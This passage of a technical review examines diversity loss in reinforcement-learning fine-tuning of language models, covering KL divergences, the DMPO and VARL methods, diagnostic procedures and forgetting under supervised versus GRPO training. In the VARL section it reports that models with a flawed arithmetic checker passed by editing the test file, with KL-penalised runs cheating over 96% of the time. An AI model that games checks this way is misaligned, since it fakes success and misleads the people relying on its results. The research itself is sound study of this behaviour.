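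*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL remains prone to mode-seeking because it still minimizes reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that they use reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy. The objection matters if the network can't match the target or training stops early, but it doesn't show that FlowRL's target is narrow.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes an alternative called DMPO, which adds a term to GRPO's loss that compares two distributions over each group of sampled answers. The target distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature. The policy's distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the answer's average log probability per token. The added term is the mean squared difference between the two distributions. Forward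 KL motivated this term, but DMPO uses squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become extremely large when the policy gives an answer very little probability.

This term is nearly insensitive to collapse because it averages log probabilities over tokens. If two correct answers of 500 tokens have average log probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 per token, the first is e^100 times as likely as the second. Yet their shares are 55% and 45%, close to the target of an even split. The comparison also excludes any answer that the policy no longer samples.

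DMPO improved results on hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. Its score for solution quality was 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on visual problems, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. It also gained 2.0% on mathematics and 2.3% on tasks unlike its training data. The better solutions could come from wider exploration during training, but these scores do not measure the range of answers the final policy gives.

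### Matching human demonstrations

All the targets so far take their proportions from the reference model, including its quirks. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses human writing as the target instead. There are examples of human writing but no formula for its probabilities, so the method trains a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish human answers from the policy's. The reward is the checker's score of 0 or 1 multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer.

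A perfect discriminator would estimate ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ and π are the frequencies of a feature in human answers and in the policy's answers. If 10% of human stories have an ominous tone and 50% of the policy's do, an ominous story scores 0.17. If only 1% of the policy's do, it scores 0.91. The policy therefore loses reward for overusing any feature the discriminator can detect. Damani and colleagues show that the expected reward is the policy's accuracy multiplied by a term that is largest when the two distributions match. They chose the Le Cam divergence, another f-divergence, to measure the mismatch because it keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

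They tested the method, VARL, on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the size of the edits stayed close to that of human programmers. Ordinary reward training reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program.
- **Writing stories.** A language model compared each story with a human one, and VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Ordinary reward training won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories were ominous, and its stories varied less across 15 features such as genre and pacing.
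- **Arithmetic with a flawed checker.** The model could pass by editing the test file. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% under VARL, which cheated about 1% of the time.

The method needs many demonstrations, and training can be unstable. It also matches the demonstrations only in the features present in the discriminator's input. When that input was whole stories, the discriminator relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues got better results by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone.

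They also compared VARL with imitating the demonstrations and then training on reward with a KL penalty. On the arithmetic task, the model trained this way cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength they tried. They attribute this to the penalty being applied token by token, but their largest penalty coefficient β was only 0.01, and at that value the target distribution multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e^100. A stronger penalty might have reduced the cheating. Because 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, a policy that matched them exactly would have cheated more than VARL did.

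## Testing a divergence explanation against measured diversity

If someone blames reverse KL for a model losing good answers in training, they could mean that the target distribution was narrow, that a limited network matched only part of a broad target, or that training never got near the target. Each of these problems affects the trained model's probabilities differently, and a developer who still has the reference model can check for these differences.

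### A procedure

The first step is to check which divergence the code applies, using the two-answer test above. The next is to draw a few hundred answers to each test prompt from the reference model and from the trained policy, and compute the probability of every answer under both. The reference samples are needed because the policy's own samples will not include the answers it has dropped. An answer drawn from the reference model shows the loss even if the policy now gives it a probability of one in a billion.

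Next, plot log(π/π_ref) against reward, one prompt at a time. Taking logarithms of the target formula gives

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

so a policy that has reached its target puts all the points on a straight line with slope 1/β. (Z varies between prompts, so each prompt has its own parallel line.) In the example with outputs A to D at β = 0.1, A is at −9.8, B and C are both at 0.2, and D is at 2.2. Their rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1.2, which gives a slope of 10.

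A slope far below 1/β usually means that training stopped early, and almost certainly does when the penalty is weak. For example, raising accuracy from 50% to 99.9% shifts the log odds of a correct answer by 6.9, which is the slope for a β of about 0.14. If the script sets β to 0.001, the slope should be 1,000. Refreshing the reference model or dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes the expected slope, so the comparison should use the effective β.

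Answers with equal rewards allow a sharper check, because they should have the same log ratio at any β. If a trained policy gave B 60% and C 2%, their log ratios would be 0.7 and −2.0, and no choice of β could explain the gap. In long texts, small changes per token add up, so two wordings of the same proof can have very different log ratios for no interesting reason. The correct answers therefore need to be grouped first, by method or by final result, so that the check compares each group's share before and after training.

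A sample of 100 correct answers can be enough to test whether a policy follows the target distribution. In the earlier softmax example, correct answers B and C start at 20% and 10%. B's share of the correct answers stays at 67% if the policy follows the target, but ordinary gradient steps raise it to about 86% by the time accuracy reaches 93%. That difference is about four times the standard error of B's share in a sample of 100.

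The next step is to repeat the training with several values of β. For unequal rewards, the log odds between two answers should change in proportion to 1/β, and the preferred answer should switch where the ratio rule predicts. For equal rewards, changing β should not affect the odds. A weaker penalty also lets training progress further in the same number of steps, so the comparison should use checkpoints of equal accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison for their 1-or-2 task by plotting reward against the entropy of valid answers for checkpoints throughout training.

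Changing the divergence tests the explanation only if the target, the source of the samples and the number of steps stay fixed. Replacing the penalty is not a valid test, because it changes the target.

One more run helps to separate a limited model from a bad route. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on correct answers in the proportions the target requires, then start reward training from that copy. The accounts predict the following:

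| Test | Narrow target | Reverse KL with a limited model | Training path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio against reward | Line with slope 1/β | Scatter that remains after training settles | Scatter that favors initially common answers |
| Odds between equally rewarded groups | Unchanged | Shift toward whatever is easiest to get right | Shift toward whatever was common |
| Larger β at equal accuracy | Evens out unequal rewards only | Keeps more groups | Matters only if it alters the early steps |
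| Another divergence, same target | Same result once training settles | Lasting difference | Difference that depends on the starting point |
| Start from a copy that covers the target | Stays at the target | Loses groups again | Keeps its groups |

A change in the odds between equally rewarded groups refutes the claim that the target alone caused the loss of diversity. If the copy learns all the groups at high accuracy and reward training does not change them, limited capacity is a poor explanation. If the copy loses as much diversity as the original did, the starting point was not the problem. Running several random seeds is worthwhile because runs that keep different answers under otherwise identical settings suggest sampling noise.

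None of this tests the reward itself. For instance, if labelers prefer familiar-sounding text, a reward model will score the more typical of two equally good answers higher, and a correctly optimized policy will reproduce that bias.

### The dispute over the cause

GX-Chen and colleagues call diversity collapse a natural consequence of solving the reinforcement learning problem correctly. Kruszewski and colleagues start from the same formula for the target distribution, but write that the source of the loss of diversity "lies not in the target distribution itself". They blame the divergence, which gradient descent minimizes using a network that can represent only some distributions.

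GX-Chen and colleagues and Kruszewski and colleagues disagree partly because they are discussing different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about learned reward models with a weak penalty, where the target itself is narrow. With a 0-or-1 checker, the target leaves a rare correct answer rare. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a fault, while Kruszewski and colleagues regard preserving the original proportions as the goal. No experiment can settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about what the goal should be.

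Experiments can settle why models trained with a checker lose answers that remain in the target. Dymetman distinguishes a "misspecification gap", between the target and the best policy the network can represent, from an "optimization gap", between that policy and the one training finds. He considers the misspecification gap more fundamental. Kruszewski and colleagues note that changing the divergence can alter both the best reachable policy and the route to it, so their results on Lean proofs cannot show which mattered.

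A proposed experiment would start training with α low, near forward KL, and raise it gradually toward reverse KL. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the path taken during training would matter. If both models had the same coverage, the limits of the network would be the better explanation. This experiment was left to future work.

Runs with α held constant at 0.25 and at 0.999 already exist as comparisons for such an experiment. The rising schedule would have to hold α at its final value for a long time, though, because near α = 1 the training signal is almost the same for any mix of correct answers. A broad policy might therefore stay broad for a while only because the signal does so little to change it.

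Two smaller experiments described earlier support the training path as the explanation. Dymetman's warm start lowered β in two stages, and in the control run by Go and colleagues, reverse KL narrowed the policy early and later let it spread out again. Dymetman's restricted policy, however, lost some correct sequences because it could not use them all and still be fully accurate.

For large language models, the 1-or-2 task is the closest thing to a test, and its result is evidence against both the target and limited capacity as explanations for lost diversity. But the task is very simple, and a long proof demands more of a network, so we can't infer from this result how much of the diversity lost in Lean came from limited capacity.

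### Varying the KL weight

Developers often respond to lost diversity by raising β, the KL weight. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In their summarization experiments, a larger β lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but also reduced the variety of summaries of a single text. The target must approach the reference model as β grows, and their reference model gave more varied answers than the RLHF policies did. Variety should therefore start to increase at some point, but they did not see this in the range they tried.

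Later results with 0-or-1 rewards are mixed. Weak penalties did not preserve diversity in the runs by Yue and colleagues or in the 1-or-2 task (β from 0.001 to 0.03), but a penalty of 0.1 did in the Lean experiment. Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by how often each model solved them. Without a penalty, GRPO made many problems easy, but the model failed a number of others in all 256 attempts. With the penalty, only three problems became unsolvable in this sense.

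The target can't explain much of this variation. At β = 0.1, the target is highly accurate even on problems that the reference model rarely solves, but the penalized Lean model gained only about 5 points on held-out problems. Unless very little of its improvement on the training problems carried over to held-out ones, that run stopped far from its target, and the penalty mostly slowed training. Slower training can preserve diversity, but so can stopping sooner, so this comparison also needs checkpoints of equal accuracy.

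Rewards that vary continuously are a harder test of the theory. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a small β left the policy with a single top-scoring action. A large β spread probability over more of the good actions, though still unevenly, and gave more probability to the bad ones. The ratio rule predicts this trade-off, and the policy was simple enough to reach its optimum.

### Supervised training that forgets more

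Two groups found in 2025 that supervised fine-tuning does more damage to what a model could already do than training with a reverse KL objective. This is the opposite of what the usual account of the two divergences predicts. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL to the distribution that supplied its examples. Forward KL is usually said to spread probability across all of a distribution's modes and reverse KL to concentrate it on a few, which would suggest that supervised fine-tuning does less damage.

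In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities. As GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much of their performance on those benchmarks, and the loss was sharpest after mathematics training.

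In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown), then tested it on the other tasks, along with mathematics and two safety tests. The supervised examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

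| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

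Both groups credit training on the model's own current samples. A policy that learns from its own answers can only reinforce answers it already produces fairly often, so each update changes their probabilities modestly. Examples from other sources may include text the model would almost never generate, and fitting them can require large changes to weights that other tasks also use.

Chen and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0 instead of 0.05) made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's group comparison, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot similarly little in most cases. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of where the samples come from separately from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. On the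 chemistry task, training the model to imitate only its own fresh correct answers gave results much like GRPO's. SimPO, which pushes a model away from stored wrong answers, gave results like those of supervised training.

The condition with fresh correct answers also shows that the label "forward KL" is little help in predicting how a training method behaves. With a 0-or-1 reward, imitating correct answers from the current policy has exactly the same average gradient as maximizing expected reward. If the answers come from a fixed pool, the same formula fits the policy to that pool by forward KL. Chen and colleagues tested an intermediate version that regenerated the pool at the start of each epoch. It matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the target task, with mild forgetting or none.

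It is less certain which measure best predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task. They tested this with a small image classifier that had to label a digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many answers were correct. Forgetting, measured on pictures of clothing, followed a single curve against this KL with an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL did nearly as well at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. For the language models, the R² dropped to 0.71. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 and report that the relation does not always hold in their experiments.

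In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the fully correct labeling closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that forward-KL training need not be destructive if its examples are close to what the model already produces. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models on correct answers sampled from their own starting versions, the models forgot more than with GRPO at comparable gains. Those answers follow the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the closest fully correct distribution to the starting model. The different result may be due to the finite pool of answers, several passes through it and a high learning rate. With a smaller learning rate, the models forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy.

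Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to its starting point. The proof treats training as a repeated projection, which filters the policy's answers and fits the policy to those that remain. Ordinary gradient steps on separate logits work differently. In the softmax example, they reach 99.9% accuracy at 1.5 nats from the starting policy, whereas the filtered model is 1.2 nats away. Reinforcement learning may well stay closer to the original model than supervised training on someone else's answers, but it doesn't generally find the closest solution.

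Defenders of the divergence account can reply that forward KL covers its own target, and a set of arithmetic examples contains no safety questions to cover. Chen and colleagues' simulations with Gaussians illustrate this. The policy started with an "old" peak representing its existing knowledge and was trained to learn a "new" one. When the policy was a single Gaussian, forward KL kept slightly more of the old peak, losing 0.64 of the overlap compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks, forward KL took probability from the old one, reducing its overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the spare peak into place and left the old one largely unchanged. But the forward-KL runs drew their samples only from the new peak, so the old peak was not part of the target the policy was trained to cover.

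In both papers, forgetting means lower accuracy on other tasks. A model can keep its score on an old benchmark while giving the same answer every time, so low forgetting is compatible with the falling pass@k curves that Yue and colleagues reported. The results refute the slogan as a guide to choosing between supervised and reinforcement training, but they don't show which of the two keeps more ways of answering a given prompt.

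### Collapse without reinforcement learning

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), written under the name janus, was an early and influential description of mode collapse in language models. It compared two OpenAI models, the original davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 turned out not to have been trained with reinforcement learning. When asked "are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly preferred 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42.

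The original title of janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus withdrew the attribution after learning that text-davinci-002 was trained by some other method. A commenter then pointed to OpenAI's description of that method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, so a forward-KL objective had apparently produced a clear example of mode collapse.

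The target matters here too, because keeping only top-rated samples could easily produce a narrow set of examples, and a model that covers only that set would also be narrow. The samples also came mostly from previously trained models, according to a reply from OpenAI's Jan Leike quoted in the comments. If some of those models had been through RLHF, the supervised model might have copied a collapse that reinforcement learning caused. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this without the training data.

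*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from the research company Conjecture, repeated the comparison with text-davinci-003, which did use RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and the untuned model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. The post suggests that the KL penalty kept the RLHF model close to its base. A penalty limits the change in entropy, but the earlier calculations showed that a weak one still allows much narrowing, and OpenAI had not published the strength it used.

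Commenters raised two objections that apply to many later studies. One pointed out that both tuned models were based on code-davinci-002, not davinci. Janus's observation that text-davinci-002's favorite numbers bore no relation to davinci's is therefore weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. The Conjecture post added code-davinci-002 to the comparison. Another commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and doubted that next-token entropy could detect this. A model that ends every story with a wedding may still spread probability over many words at each step.

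### What the theory leaves out

The target formula treats each output to each prompt as a separate item. It implies no change for a prompt that never appears in training, because neither the reward nor the penalty applies there. In real networks, training changes the outputs for those prompts too, and the forgetting experiments measure this change. janus suspected that collapse also spreads to unfamiliar prompts. The example was a satirical forum story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which text-davinci-002 kept having the narrator leave almost at once. This example is weak evidence, because the narrator also left in six of ten stories when the Conjecture researchers ran the prompt on davinci at a low temperature.

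Defenders of the divergence explanation can reply that the formula still identifies the optimum for every trained prompt, and that shared weights limit the model or affect the training path. This is reasonable, but the explanation then depends mostly on the parts of the theory that make the fewest numerical predictions. Calculations of how a training step on one text changes the probability of another, like those in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are a start, but they describe small steps, and a long training run has thousands.

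The theory also doesn't determine which differences between answers matter. The ratio rule holds for any grouping of equally rewarded texts, whether by wording, method or final answer, and a policy can keep its proportions under one grouping while losing them under another. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues' chat models became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. To suit their subject, Kruszewski and colleagues counted the tactics (proof commands) and premises in Lean proofs. Models that used a wider variety of tactics and premises tended to solve more problems in 256 attempts but fewer on the first try.

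The theory doesn't specify how to group answers when measuring diversity. That is defensible, since the formula works for every grouping and people who know what the answers are for can choose one. But they have to choose before looking at the results, because with enough groupings to pick from, almost any model can look collapsed or diverse.

Finally, a model that has stopped giving an answer to one prompt may still give it to another. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter printing a random number, the model's choices became fairly even, more so than davinci's. Its descriptions of letters had been rearrangements of the same lines and rectangles, but they became more varied when the prompt included a few examples that each took a different approach. Raising the sampling temperature didn't produce this variety. At 1.4 the answers to the question about bugs barely changed,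 and at 1.9 they became nonsense. Chen and colleagues cite related work on forgetting, in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that seemed lost.

This is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns π(y|x) and so allows a different distribution for every prompt x. But it does limit what a pass@k curve can prove. If a solution doesn't appear in 256 attempts at one prompt, it may be missing from the network, or the prompt may no longer lead to it. Running the same problems with several wordings of the prompt, including one that asks for an unusual method, would help distinguish the two. Testing the starting model on the same prompts is also necessary, because a prompt that names a method may help any model find it.
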